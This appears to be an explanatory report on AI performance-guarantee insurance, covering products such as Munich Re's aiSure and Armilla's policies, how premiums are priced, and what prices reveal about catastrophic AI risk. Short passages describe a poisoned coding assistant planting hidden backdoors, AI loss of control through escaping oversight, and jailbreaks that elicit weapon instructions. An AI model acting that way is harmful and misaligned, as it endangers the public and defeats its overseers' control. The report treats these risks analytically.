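# AI performance-guarantee insurance and what its prices show about catastrophic risk

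## Insurance terms and the AI risks at issue

AI performance-guarantee insurance is business insurance that pays when an AI model performs worse than an agreed, measured standard. It is a small and fairly young line of insurance. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) dates the German reinsurer Munich Re's product to 2018. Several smaller firms have since entered the wider market for AI cover.

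Suppose a bank licenses a model that flags fraudulent card payments. The developer promises that the model will catch at least 90% of fraud, but over the following year it catches 84%. The bank's records show roughly how much money it lost, and an insurer backing the promise pays compensation. Now suppose a general-purpose model gives a stranger the missing steps for making a biological weapon, and the stranger uses the weapon. Most of the victims have never dealt with the developer, and there is no record of past cases from which to estimate the odds. Insurers already sell cover for models like the bank's. Whether we can learn anything about the risk of a biological attack from the price of that cover depends on what insurers take into account when they set it.

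### How an insurer makes money from uncertain losses

An insurance policyholder pays a premium, usually once a year, and the insurer agrees to pay for losses of a stated kind up to a maximum, called the policy limit. The policyholder normally bears the first part of any loss, called the deductible. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study by authors from insurers, AI developers and universities, describes the deductible as a control on moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss.

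To set a premium, the insurer starts from the expected loss: the probability of each possible loss times its size, summed. A 2% yearly chance of losing $250,000 gives an expected loss of $5,000. An insurer that charged exactly $5,000 would go out of business sooner or later, because it also has staff to pay and bad years to survive. Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015), in *Insurability of Cyber Risk*, break a workable premium into parts:

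premium = expected loss + safety loading + expense loading

The safety loading covers the risk that claims exceed the average in a given year and the risk that the insurer's estimate of that average is wrong.

Pooling reduces the first worry. *Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot* (August 2026), by the reinsurer Gen Re, describes a hypothetical insurer with 10,000 policies against cyber incidents. Each policy costs $15,000 a year and has a limit of $2 million, so the premium rate, which is the premium as a percentage of the limit, is 0.75%. About 2% of policyholders have an incident each year, at an average cost of $250,000. The figures below show the results for pools of different sizes, assuming that every claim costs exactly $250,000 and that an incident at one firm doesn't make an incident at another more or less likely. The typical swing is the standard deviation, a common measure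 of how far a year's result strays from the average.

| Policies in the pool | Expected claims cost | Typical swing | Swing as a share of expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | $35,000 | 700% |
| 100 | $500,000 | $350,000 | 70% |
| 10,000 | $50 million | $3.5 million | 7% |

A single firm can't predict whether it will have a loss in the coming year, but the insurer with 10,000 policies can expect total claims of about $43 million to $57 million in about 95% of years. It collects $150 million in premiums and pays about $50 million in claims on average, so its loss ratio (claims paid divided by premiums earned) is about 33%. The other $100 million covers brokers, staff, capital and profit. Insurers also invest premiums until claims fall due, and this income can make a year profitable even when claims and expenses exceed premiums.

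All of this assumes that policyholders' losses are independent. Gen Re then supposes that 4,000 of the 10,000 policyholders use the same AI coding assistant, and that someone has poisoned the underlying model so that the code it recommends contains a hidden backdoor. If an attacker opened the backdoor everywhere at once, claims could reach the full $2 million limit on each of the 4,000 policies, for a total of $8 billion, or 53 years of premium. Insurers call this correlated loss, meaning that one cause produces claims from many policyholders at once. Adding customers to the pool doesn't help if they use the same assistant.

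An insurer can pass part of its risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. In much cyber reinsurance, the reinsurer takes a fixed share of both premiums and losses. Gen Re reports that many such contracts cap the reinsurer's losses, generally at around 300% of the premium it receives. If a reinsurer took half of the invented book on those terms, it would collect $75 million and pay at most $225 million. The original insurer would bear the remaining $7.8 billion or so.

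Insurers also hold capital against bad years, and capital costs money. If two risks have the same expected loss, the more variable one needs more capital and so carries a higher premium. Rare disasters can therefore raise a premium, but only to a limited extent. Trout and colleagues explain that European rules base minimum capital on the size of loss expected once in 200 years. A single event with a yearly probability of one in ten thousand has little effect on that minimum.

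The policy limit further reduces how much a rare disaster adds to the premium. If an event has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of happening each year and would do $10 billion of damage, the expected damage to society is $1 million a year. An insurer that covers the event up to a limit of $10 million counts only $1,000 a year of expected loss, because it would never pay more than the limit. If the policy excludes the event, the insurer counts nothing. A premium is therefore evidence about the losses a policy covers, up to its limit, and may reflect those accurately while leaving out the larger danger.

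### Three ways to design the payment

The bank with the fraud model could buy protection in several forms, and the differences matter for what a price can reveal.

First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own loss. For example, a bank adds up the money it refunded to defrauded customers, a claims adjuster checks the sum, and the insurer pays it, minus the deductible.

Liability cover pays what the policyholder owes to other people. If the model wrongly freezes a shopkeeper's account for a month and the shopkeeper sues, the insurer pays for the bank's legal defence and any damages. The price of such a policy depends on the law as well as the technology, because harm that no court would hold the bank responsible for produces no claim. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites an estimate that liability insurers supply 90% of the money injured people receive through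 the courts and settlements. He also expects moral hazard to be worse than in first-party cover, because the injury falls on someone other than the policyholder, whereas a person with fire insurance still has reason to avoid being hurt in a fire.

A third design, index insurance, pays out when a measurement crosses a set threshold, whatever the actual loss. Familiar versions use rainfall or the magnitude of an earthquake. The bank's contract might pay $50,000 for every percentage point by which the catch rate falls short of 90%, so a rate of 84% would bring $300,000. Nobody has to investigate what the missed fraud cost, which makes the policy cheap to run and, according to Trout and colleagues, reduces moral hazard. The drawback is basis risk, the chance that the payment and the real loss differ. The bank would receive the same $300,000 whether the shortfall consisted of small thefts or one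 emptied corporate account.

A performance guarantee shares features with the last two designs. A developer promises its customer that a model will meet a stated metric and owes compensation if the model does not. Leung and colleagues describe Munich Re's version as contractual liability cover, in which the insurer pays what the developer owes under its promise. The trigger, the event or measurement that makes the policy pay, is the model's failure to meet the metric.

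### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers have long used a checklist to decide whether private cover for a risk can work at all. It goes back to the insurance scholar Baruch Berliner, who published it in 1982. Biener and colleagues count nine criteria in his scheme, some of them about law and public policy. Leung and colleagues count eight and condense them to six:

- The loss happens by chance and is not a foregone conclusion.
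- The insurer can estimate how likely the loss is and how large it would be.
- One policyholder's loss does not make another's more likely.
- The largest possible loss has a ceiling that the insurer could pay and survive.
- Some premium exists that covers the insurer's costs and that customers will accept.
- The policyholder does not cause the loss on purpose, or grow careless because it has cover.

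Few real risks meet every criterion for insurability. Biener and colleagues examined 994 cyber losses from 1971 to 2009 and found that 16.8% were linked to a loss at another firm. Such links count against the criterion that losses be independent, yet a cyber insurance market exists. Insurers responded to their poor knowledge of the odds by setting high deductibles and low limits, and some risk managers found the resulting policies of little use. An insurer may therefore still cover a risk that does badly on the criteria, but agree to pay only a small part of the worst outcome.

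### Misuse, loss of control and widespread system failure

Catastrophic risk here means the risk of mass harm from AI, and such harm could come about by three routes.

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. The standard worry is that someone will use AI to help make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), a survey of the evidence, describes models that give instructions for making pathogens and help to fix laboratory errors. In one study it cites, an OpenAI model beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. It is less clear how much this raises the actual danger, because an attacker would still need equipment, controlled materials and practical skill. Early experiments found that AI gave novices little or no advantage over an internet search, but a later one, which used models without the relevant safeguards, found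 that AI helped substantially on harmless stand-in tasks.

Cyberattacks are the other main form of misuse. According to the February report, no AI system was known to have carried out a real attack from start to finish by itself. By July, however, Trout and colleagues were describing a model from the developer Anthropic, announced in April, that could automate attacks end to end.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible. For this to happen, the report says, a system must be able to escape oversight, tend to use its abilities that way, and be deployed with enough access to do damage. Experts disagree sharply about the likelihood. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that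 AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. The report treats loss of control separately from ordinary unreliability, such as invented facts or faulty code. For example, a fraud-detection model that misses too many thefts is unreliable but still under its operators' control.

Widespread system failure can happen without malicious use or a misbehaving AI. When many organisations depend on one model or platform, a single breakdown can harm them all at once. Three providers account for more than 80% of business deployments of the large models on which other AI products run, according to Trout and colleagues. They compare the risk to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty update to security software disabled computers around the world and cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. Failures could also build up as many AI agents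 interact, even if each works more or less as its makers intended.

The strength of the evidence varies by route. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on incident records through August, lists misuse and risks to critical systems among those that already appear more clearly in model tests and real events.

The term "catastrophic" has no standard threshold. Insurers apply it to losses from roughly hundreds of millions of dollars upward. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most capable models, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) also requires the incident to involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,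 or evades its developer's or user's control, so an outage alone does not qualify, however expensive it is. Trout and colleagues use a much higher threshold of $50 billion for what they call societal-scale risks.

### Why a safety coalition would care

A safety agreement is a commitment among AI developers to common safety practices, such as running the same tests before releasing a model or sharing reports of dangerous incidents. The developers that join form a safety coalition. Such a coalition has little reason to deal with the bank's fraud model, because the bank can read the test results, negotiate a guarantee and switch to another supplier. The victims of an engineered epidemic have no contract with the developer that they could cancel. Trout makes a similar distinction between accidents that hurt a firm's customers and accidents that hurt outsiders, and he argues that market pressure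 does much to keep products safe for customers.

Courts could in principle make the developer pay, but only up to the value of its assets. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. Trout assessed whether the leading developers could pay a sudden bill of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have paid. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster.

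Real catastrophes can cost far more than that. Trout and colleagues put American losses at roughly $150 billion from the attacks of 11 September 2001 and about $20 trillion from the COVID-19 pandemic. The second figure is several times the market value of any of these companies in 2025. Once liability is large enough to bankrupt a developer, its shareholders lose the same amount however much greater the damage is, so their stake gives them no financial reason to spend money specifically on preventing larger disasters.

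Developers have some selfish reasons to cooperate. Trout expects that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, would damage the reputation of the whole industry, including firms that had been careful. But a company that delays a release for more testing bears the full cost of the delay and may lose customers to a faster rival, and its safety research also benefits competitors who didn't help fund it. Nuclear operators faced a similar problem after Three Mile Island and set up a common institute to inspect one another's plants. An AI safety agreement would need a comparable way to make membership worthwhile. Cheaper insurance could be one, if insurers expect members' claims to cost less.

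## How AI performance guarantees work and why insurers sell them

Munich Re began insuring AI models in 2018. One of its earliest clients was Fraugster, a Berlin start-up whose software decided within milliseconds whether an online payment was fraudulent. According to Intelligent Insurer's *Munich Re validates start-up Fraugster's AI-based platform* (2018), Munich Re's analysts tested the software before the company insured it against fraudulent payments that it wrongly accepted. *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022) reports that Munich Re sold this kind of cover under the name aiSure and at first found few buyers. Business grew as more companies adopted AI, and in 2021 Munich Re formed a dedicated team. In *Insuring Non-Determinism* (Deighan and Diesinger, 2025), Peter Bärnreuther, an underwriter on the team, said that it was still studying every case individually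 in October 2025.

### The insurers' argument

The case for performance guarantees starts with the fact that all AI models make mistakes. When a conventional program gives a wrong answer, a programmer can usually find the faulty line and fix it. Bärnreuther says a model that has learned from data may be right 99.5% of the time, but nobody can promise 100%. Munich Re argues in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that even the best data scientists and the strictest internal controls would leave some errors, and that a business relying on the model has to bear their cost or pay someone else to.

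Second, insurers can count these errors. In *Insuring AI*, Prosiegel (2023), Munich Re's underwriting lead for AI in North America, compares a model's predictions to an insurer's portfolio of policies. Any prediction can be wrong, just as any policy can produce a claim. If a model checks a million payments a year and has an error rate (the share of its outputs that are wrong by an agreed measure) of 0.1%, it will make about 1,000 mistakes a year. If the mistakes were independent, the yearly count would stay within about 60 of that figure in 95% of years. The insurer takes on the risk that the model makes more errors than expected. Reinsurers already take a similar risk when they cover another insurer against a higher loss ratio than expected.

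Munich Re's current product page, *aiSure*, briefly mentions a weakness in the comparison between a model's predictions and insurance policies. A model will repeat a mistake until someone notices and corrects it, so a million predictions from one model give an insurer less protection than a million policies with unrelated policyholders.

A merchant considering a new fraud detector can't easily tell how well it will work, so it may insist on a long trial before buying. Munich Re also argues that a guarantee with real compensation makes much of this testing unnecessary and speeds up the sale. Most of its AI clients are vendors, and most of those vendors are start-ups. Bärnreuther says their products may be good, but customers have had little time to learn to trust them. He compares Munich Re's review to a certificate from TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, except that Munich Re also pays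 if its judgement is wrong. A start-up could promise compensation without an insurer, but it might not have the money to keep the promise, and the potential debt would weaken its balance sheet.

Munich Re makes a related argument to companies that use AI in their own operations. Many test a model but never deploy it, partly because executives worry about the losses it could cause. Insurance lets them pay a known premium to cover some of those possible losses.

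It is hard to tell whether guarantees increase sales. Bärnreuther says two clients, the solar software company raicoon and the battery analytics company TWAICE, sold more after they offered guarantees, but he gives no sales figures. A company confident enough to guarantee its product might have sold more even without insurance.

Michael von Gablenz, the head of Munich Re's AI team, describes the premium as a form of "soft regulation" because it signals the quality of a model, according to an interview summarised on the company's page *Generating content with AI*. A vendor with a more reliable model pays less, which gives vendors a reason to improve their models. Quality here means how steadily a model meets the metric in its contract.

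### A contract from start to finish

To get a contract for a fraud detector, the vendor first fills out a form explaining the model's purpose and type and how the vendor measures its performance. Munich Re's data scientists then talk to the people who built the model.

The two sides have to agree on a metric. Fraugster's later guarantee used the chargeback rate, as Munich Re's *Case Study* (2021) explains. A chargeback occurs when a card issuer reverses a payment, typically because the cardholder has reported it as fraudulent. The rate is convenient because merchants already track chargebacks and each one has a definite cost. The two sides also agree on which uses the guarantee covers. Michael Berger, who headed the AI team before von Gablenz, explained in Emerj's *Creating Insurance Policies for AI Applications* that Munich Re cannot guarantee a model's performance outside the uses it has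 assessed. For example, a guarantee for a fraud detector trained only on clothing sales might not cover airline tickets.

Munich Re then reviews how the vendor builds and maintains the model. It looks at where the data come from, who labels them and whether the labelling stays consistent over time, as well as how the model is trained, tested, monitored and retrained. Good past results are less reassuring if the vendor would need months to repair the model after criminals change their methods. Bärnreuther wants to know whether the team could retrain a model quickly and release the new version the next day.

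Munich Re then analyses the model's past performance, including stress tests and how results vary over time and between groups of cases. This variation matters as well as the average. Suppose two models each catch 95% of fraud on average, but one catches between 94% and 96% each month and the other between 85% and 99%. If the guarantee promises 93% every month, the second model is much more likely to fall short. Berger's team therefore estimates how likely each possible result is (a probability distribution for the metric) and uses this to help set the threshold and the premium.

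Past results can't reveal everything, because the world may change after the test. Prosiegel sets out the problem in mathematical form. Let X be the information a model receives about a payment, and let Y be the correct answer, fraud or no fraud. The conditions in which the model works are then

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

Here P(X) describes how common each kind of payment is, and P(Y | X) is the probability that a payment of a given kind is fraudulent. A change in P(X) is called covariate shift, and a change in P(Y | X) is called concept drift. Both are forms of drift, which is a change after the test in the data a model receives or in how inputs relate to correct answers.

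Drift has already caused Munich Re several small losses. Bärnreuther told Deighan and Diesinger about an insured fraud detector that had learned to treat last-minute hotel bookings as a strong sign of fraud. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, many honest customers started to book at short notice. The model blocked more legitimate payments and missed more fraudulent ones, and the vendor couldn't retrain it fast enough. Munich Re's AI policies last only one year, so the company can review the model and change the terms each year.

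After the analysis, the parties set the threshold. A stricter guarantee is a better selling point but costs more to insure, so the vendor has to weigh the two. The vendor then writes the guarantee into its contract with the customer. In Fraugster's case, the guarantee was backed by a separate policy from Great Lakes Insurance, a Munich Re subsidiary, which had exclusions, a deductible and a limit.

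If the model performs worse than guaranteed, the customer reports the failure and supplies proof. The vendor compensates the customer and sends the evidence to Munich Re, which reimburses the vendor. Suppose a group of merchants takes €100 million in card payments during the year. The vendor has guaranteed a chargeback rate of no more than 0.5%, and the actual rate is 0.8%. The excess chargebacks come to €300,000, which the vendor pays to the merchants. The vendor then recovers €250,000 from its insurer if the policy has a €50,000 deductible.

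Both sides need reliable records for this to work. According to Berger, vendors log their models' predictions and obtain the "ground truth", the actual outcomes that the predictions can be checked against. He adds that tying compensation to the size of the shortfall discourages people from exaggerating a failure. If a contract paid €300,000 as soon as the catch rate fell below 90%, a customer with a rate of 90.1% could gain €300,000 by altering a few records. When the payment grows in proportion to the shortfall, the same change brings very little.

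### Solar panels, batteries and mortgages

Munich Re's other published cases use the same arrangement with different metrics, and in some of them the vendor promises much more than Fraugster did. The Austrian company raicoon (2023), which sells software that monitors solar power plants, guaranteed that the software would detect every measurable fault and never raise a false alarm. If the software fails at either, raicoon compensates the customer for the whole loss, and a Munich Re company reimburses raicoon.

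A model doesn't have to be perfect to carry a 100% guarantee, but every error can produce a claim, so the premium has to cover routine mistakes as well as unusually bad years. Under Fraugster's guarantee, by contrast, merchants bear the ordinary level of chargebacks and receive compensation only for the excess. Bärnreuther says Munich Re could accept raicoon's promise with confidence because the company had a lot of performance data.

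The Israeli start-up FUGU also compensates merchants for individual errors. If FUGU accepts a payment under its guarantee and the payment proves fraudulent, the merchant receives the value of the transaction (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2023, *Munich Re to insure Israeli startup's fraud prevention solution*). Munich Re insures the guarantee.

TWAICE, a battery analytics company, uses operating data to estimate a battery's state of health, a measure of how far the battery has deteriorated. If the estimate is outside the guaranteed accuracy, the customer receives eight times what it paid for the analytics. TWAICE's *guaranteed performance or your money back*, a notice for a webinar with Munich Re, gives the permitted error as 2%. This resembles index insurance, because the payment doesn't depend on the customer's loss. A bus company that paid €500 for the analysis would receive €4,000 whether the bad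 estimate did no harm or led it to scrap a good battery worth €50,000.

In the mortgage case, the insurer directly covers the company that suffers the loss, with no vendor between them. Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* describes a large regional bank that wanted to use its own AI models instead of human valuers to value properties before making loans. The bank worried that a model would overvalue a property at signing, so that the property would be worth less than the bank believed if the borrower stopped paying. Munich Re reviewed the models and agreed to pay the bank for losses from mistakes that a human valuer would not have made.

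This own-damage form of aiSure is first-party cover, and its benchmark is human performance rather than a fixed percentage. The benchmark could be hard to apply, since two valuers may disagree about the same house. The cover also leaves some large losses with the bank. If a sound valuation becomes too high only because house prices later fall, the contract doesn't count that as a model error. A newer form of cover for American mortgage lenders makes a similar distinction. According to Munich Re's summary of a *Financial Times* report, it would pay for "excess" defaults due to errors in a credit model, while the lender would keep the risk of a general economic downturn.

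### Bias, copyright and harmful output

The third form of aiSure covers liability. A university that uses AI to sort applications can insure itself against lawsuits alleging that the model discriminated against a protected group. Similar cover protects companies that make or use image generators against lawsuits claiming that a generated picture is too close to a copyrighted one.

Munich Re tries to express these risks as an error rate. Berger told Computer Weekly (*Munich Re sees strong growth in AI insurance*) that his team translates discrimination into a ratio of errors on an agreed measure of fairness. The measure might compare how often a hiring model rejects qualified men and qualified women. For copyright, the insurer generates many images, checks how many are too similar to protected works and estimates how often a real user would get such an image.

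This translation is less reliable for discrimination than for fraud because, as Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* acknowledges, researchers' measures of fairness don't necessarily match legal definitions of discrimination. A model can pass its test and its owner can still lose in court. Researchers have also shown that some measures of fairness conflict with one another. If many companies use the same biased model, large groups of people may sue together.

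Generative models are harder to guarantee because a question to a chatbot may have many acceptable answers. In the same white paper, Munich Re asks clients to test the model on one specified task, limit the topics and format of users' questions, and define what counts as a false answer. Many generative products run on a large model that another company maintains and may change with little warning. If that model gets worse, Munich Re can suspend the guarantee, change the threshold or raise the fee.

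The white paper also comes closer to addressing misuse than any published client case. Munich Re notes that users can coax generative models into giving instructions for building a bomb, and it treats harmful content as a kind of underperformance that it could insure if a client met its conditions. A dangerous answer would then count as an error, much as an invented court case would. Testing can estimate how often a model gives forbidden answers, but finding out how much damage someone could do with one would take a different investigation.

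### Armilla, Mosaic and Chaucer

Armilla, a Canadian company founded in 2020, began with a product much like Munich Re's vendor guarantee and later added broader insurance. It is a coverholder at Lloyd's of London, so underwriters in that insurance market authorise it to issue policies on their behalf and carry the main insurance risk themselves. Lloyd's record of the company, *Armilla AI*, lists a product warranty and a liability policy, both of which Armilla designed during a 2023 programme for new insurance businesses.

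Armilla's warranty pays if a vendor's AI misses a threshold in the vendor's contract with its customer. The insurer Chaucer and the reinsurer Greenlight Re back it. Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* describes a vendor that guaranteed the accuracy of its contract-review tool to a hesitant customer. Another vendor used a warranty to support its promises about the data security of a bank's AI assistant, including its resistance to jailbreaking (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions). This suggests that a guarantee can cover some security properties as well as accuracy, if the parties can agree on a test.

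Armilla launched the liability policy on 30 April 2025 (Armilla, 2025). It pays legal costs and damages when other people suffer losses because an AI system has failed to perform as intended. Insurance Journal attributes the launch to demand for broader protection than the warranty offered. Chaucer led the underwriters, and the policy was at first available to policyholders in the United States, for claims anywhere in the world. As with the warranty, underperformance triggered payment, but the amount now depended on what the injured party could claim.

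In January 2026 Armilla (2026) raised the limit to as much as $25 million per organisation and widened the policy. The new version includes traditional general liability cover, which normally extends to bodily injury. It also lists damage to other people's property, harmful decisions by AI agents, leaks of private data and investigations under AI laws. Armilla calls this "all-risks" cover, although the policy limit still applies.

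Three weeks later Chaucer and Armilla introduced Vanguard AI, which combines Armilla's AI liability policy with Chaucer's insurance for cyberattacks and failures of technology services. The AI limits are $25 million or more, and the cyber and technology cover adds $10 million (Armilla, 2026). If an AI agent discloses customer records during a cyberattack, rules agreed in advance help decide how much of the loss each policy covers. Chaucer's head of cyber insurance, Piers Tuggey, said the company wanted to stop AI losses from distorting types of insurance whose prices had never accounted for them.

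In February 2026 Mosaic, a specialist insurer based in Bermuda, began selling a narrower product, which covers AI vendors using Munich Re's aiSure and has an initial limit of 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. Mosaic handles the underwriting and marketing, according to *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026). Dennis Bertram, who runs Mosaic's AI underwriting, gave examples of possible guarantees in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. A property valuation might have to fall within 10% of the final sale price, or a fraud detector might have to find at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. Before insuring a guarantee, Mosaic requires past data comparing the model's predictions with real outcomes.

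The table sets out the main forms of cover. For liability policies it lists the policyholder as the direct beneficiary.

| Cover | Trigger | Direct beneficiary | Policy limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiSure, vendor guarantee | Model misses the metric promised to a customer | Vendor, which compensates the customer | Set for each client |
| aiSure, own damage | Company's own model underperforms | Company using the model | Set for each client |
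| aiSure, liability | Lawsuit over discrimination, copyright or other harm | Company facing the lawsuit | Set for each client |
| Armilla warranty | Model misses a contractual threshold | Vendor's customer, through the warranty | Not stated |
| Armilla liability policy | Claim or investigation after an AI failure | Company facing the claim | Up to $25 million per organisation |
| Mosaic with aiSure | Model misses the target in the policy | AI vendor | Up to 15 million in euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars |
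| Vanguard AI | AI failure, cyberattack or failure of a technology service | Policyholder | $25 million or more for AI, plus $10 million for cyber and technology |

### Frequent small losses

Munich Re's product page describes its AI insurance as suited to "high frequency, low severity events" and contrasts it with traditional casualty policies, which protect against catastrophic loss. A fraud detector, for example, may make hundreds of mistakes a week that each cost little but add up to a serious sum over a year. These mistakes also provide plenty of data. Most of Munich Re's published clients face losses of this kind, and none is a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models.

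A small measured error can still have grave consequences. One published client, SeismicAI, sells an earthquake warning system with a performance guarantee, and Berger told Emerj that Munich Re also insures products that lives depend on. In such cases the metric may be a detection rate, which largely leaves out the harm to people from a missed detection.

Ordinary business errors can also cause large losses. Zillow, an American property company, used AI to forecast house prices for its programme of buying and reselling homes. The forecasts were wrong, and the company closed the programme in 2021. About 2,000 employees lost their jobs, according to Munich Re's *Mind the Gap* (2024), and Bärnreuther puts the financial loss at more than $300 million. Mosaic's limit of $15 million would cover less than 5% of that.

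Munich Re worries most about many models failing together. Bärnreuther told Deighan and Diesinger that a new attack could defeat several fraud detectors at once, and that an update to a widely used general-purpose model could make many clients' products worse on the same day. Munich Re therefore caps the total fraud-detection risk it insures. For copyright cover, it tries to choose clients that rely on different underlying models.

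The wider liability policies cover kinds of harm that a performance guarantee usually leaves out. In *Mind the Gap*, Munich Re concludes that existing business insurance in the United States would probably cover many injuries and much physical damage caused by AI, but that cover for discrimination and purely financial losses is patchier. This helps explain why the early AI products concentrated on money lost through bad predictions. Armilla's 2026 policy is a dedicated AI policy that covers physical harm, so its price should reflect some risk of injury. But the policy pays at most $25 million, so its price cannot reflect losses beyond that amount. The limit is one-fortieth of the $1 billion in property damage at which California's SB 53 can treat an incident as catastrophic.

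Little public evidence is available to check these prices. Bertram told The Royal Gazette that insurers have claims experience with this type of cover going back to 2018, but he gave no figures. Neither Munich Re nor later entrants publish premiums and claims for AI performance cover as a separate line of business, so outsiders can't calculate its loss ratio or find out whether models with cheaper insurance have failed less often.

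## How test results become a premium

Suppose a company sells software that estimates the health of used electric-car batteries, and dealers use the estimates to set resale prices. An estimate counts as an error if it is off by two percentage points or more. Engineers measure the true health of 10,000 batteries. The company tests the software on them and finds 200 errors, a rate of 2%. It then guarantees the next year's 100,000 estimates, promising to pay customers $500 for each error beyond 2.5% of the total. An insurer that takes over this guarantee has to use the test result to set a premium.

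### Sampling error and drift

The 2% is only an estimate, because a different 10,000 batteries would have produced a slightly different count. Statisticians measure this uncertainty with the standard error:

√(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.0014, or 0.14 percentage points

The true rate very probably lies between 1.7% and 2.3%. If it is exactly 2% and doesn't change, the model will make about 2,000 errors during the year, with a standard deviation of 44. The guarantee pays only from the 2,501st error, which is more than 11 standard deviations above 2,000, so a payout is nearly impossible in that case. Even after allowing for the chance that the test batteries were unusually easy, the probability of any payout is about 1 in 3,000 and the expected loss is about $6.

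All of this assumes that next year's batteries resemble the ones in the test. Suppose there is a 5% chance that drift will raise the error rate to 4%. The model would then make 4,000 errors, 1,500 more than the guarantee allows, and the payout would be $750,000. The expected loss from drift is 5% of that, or $37,500. Most of the premium therefore covers the risk that future batteries will differ from the tested ones. Testing ten times as many batteries would reduce the $6 but not the $37,500.

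The proportions depend on how much margin the guarantee leaves. If the vendor promised exactly 2%, the model would miss the target about half the time even without drift, and these small misses would cost about $29,000 a year on average.

To add the insurer's loadings to the expected loss, Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, a study of liability cover for AI models, use this formula:

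premium = (1 + μ) × expected claims + r × (tail loss − expected claims)

The loading μ covers administration and profit. The tail loss is the average of claims in the worst 5% of years, which statisticians call conditional value-at-risk. The rate r is the yearly cost of the capital the insurer holds against such years. The case study uses 15% for μ and 6% for r, and the table applies those values to the battery guarantee.

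| Chance that drift raises the error rate to 4% | Expected claims | Tail loss | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | About $6 | About $125 | About $14 |
| 2% | $15,000 | $300,000 | $34,350 |
| 5% | $37,500 | $750,000 | $85,875 |
| 10% | $75,000 | $750,000 | $126,750 |

Raising the chance of drift from 2% to 10% almost quadruples the premium, though the test result is the same in every row. The insurer has to estimate the chance of drift from other evidence, such as the model's performance over time or the vendor's record of retraining it.

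Another pricing model, from Ge and Zhu's *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (2023), has a separate term for this uncertainty. Their example is an AI that diagnoses COVID-19. They multiply the number of users by the sum of two losses, one from ordinary diagnostic errors and one from the AI's remaining unpredictability. The developer can reduce ordinary errors by collecting more training data, but its efforts don't affect the unpredictability. Ge and Zhu expect the unpredictability to shrink as people learn more about AI, and suggest that insurers adjust premiums as it does.

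Insurers sell cover for drift. Munich Re's *insure ai* describes a model from the company MKIII that helps credit unions decide on loans. The insurance covers losses from prediction errors, drift in the data and changes in borrowers' behaviour.

### Inverse conformal prediction

Munich Re has published a method for estimating how often a model will fail, which is the first part of the calculation. The method is described in *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023), a paper by four Munich Re employees and two Oxford researchers. Regression here means predicting a number, such as a battery's health. In Munich Re's *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance*, von Gablenz lists this line of work among the company's main research areas.

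The method reverses conformal prediction, an established technique in which the user chooses a probability and gets an interval. For example, a dealer might ask for a range that will contain a battery's true health 90% of the time. An insurer starts with the range, which the contract fixes at two points either side of the estimate, and needs the probability that the true value will fall outside it.

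The insurer begins with calibration scores. It takes cases that the vendor did not use to train the model and records the distance between the model's estimate and the correct answer for each one. In the battery example, this gives 10,000 scores, which the insurer sorts from smallest to largest.

The insurer then builds a set of nested intervals. For an interval that misses no more than 10% of the time, it takes the score about nine-tenths of the way up the sorted list. If that score is 1.2 points, the interval for a new battery is the model's estimate plus or minus 1.2 points. This works because a new battery from the same source as the test batteries is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. A lower miss rate requires a wider interval, and each wider interval contains all the narrower ones.

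The insurer then finds the widest of these intervals that fits inside the contract's tolerance. In the test, 9,800 batteries had scores below two points, so the widest interval uses the 9,800th-lowest score. A new battery has at least a 9,800 in 10,001 chance of scoring no higher than that. The estimated failure probability is the remainder, 201 in 10,001, or 2.01%.

For the battery contract, this is almost the same as counting the errors. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces to a count when the tolerance is the same for every case and the inputs don't change. The method is more useful when the tolerance varies, as in a guarantee that house valuations will fall within 10% of the price. The failure probability then differs from house to house, so the insurer calculates it for a further set of typical houses and takes the average. The insurer doesn't need to know the correct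 prices of those houses.

The paper's main theorem concerns this average:

P(correct answer is within the tolerance) ≥ 1 − c × (expected value of the estimated failure probability)

For the version described above, c is 1, so on average the estimate is at least as high as the true failure rate. Another version makes better use of scarce data by retraining the model many times, leaving out one case each time. Its c is 2, so an estimate of 2% would prove only that the model fails no more than 4% of the time, which is well above the battery guarantee's 2.5%. Singh and colleagues found that in practice this version behaved as if c were about 1.

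The theorem has two conditions. First, the relation between the input and the correct answer, P(Y | X), must be the same in use as in the test. Second, any input that occurs in use must have been possible in the test, though it may be more or less common.

### Which kinds of drift the method can correct

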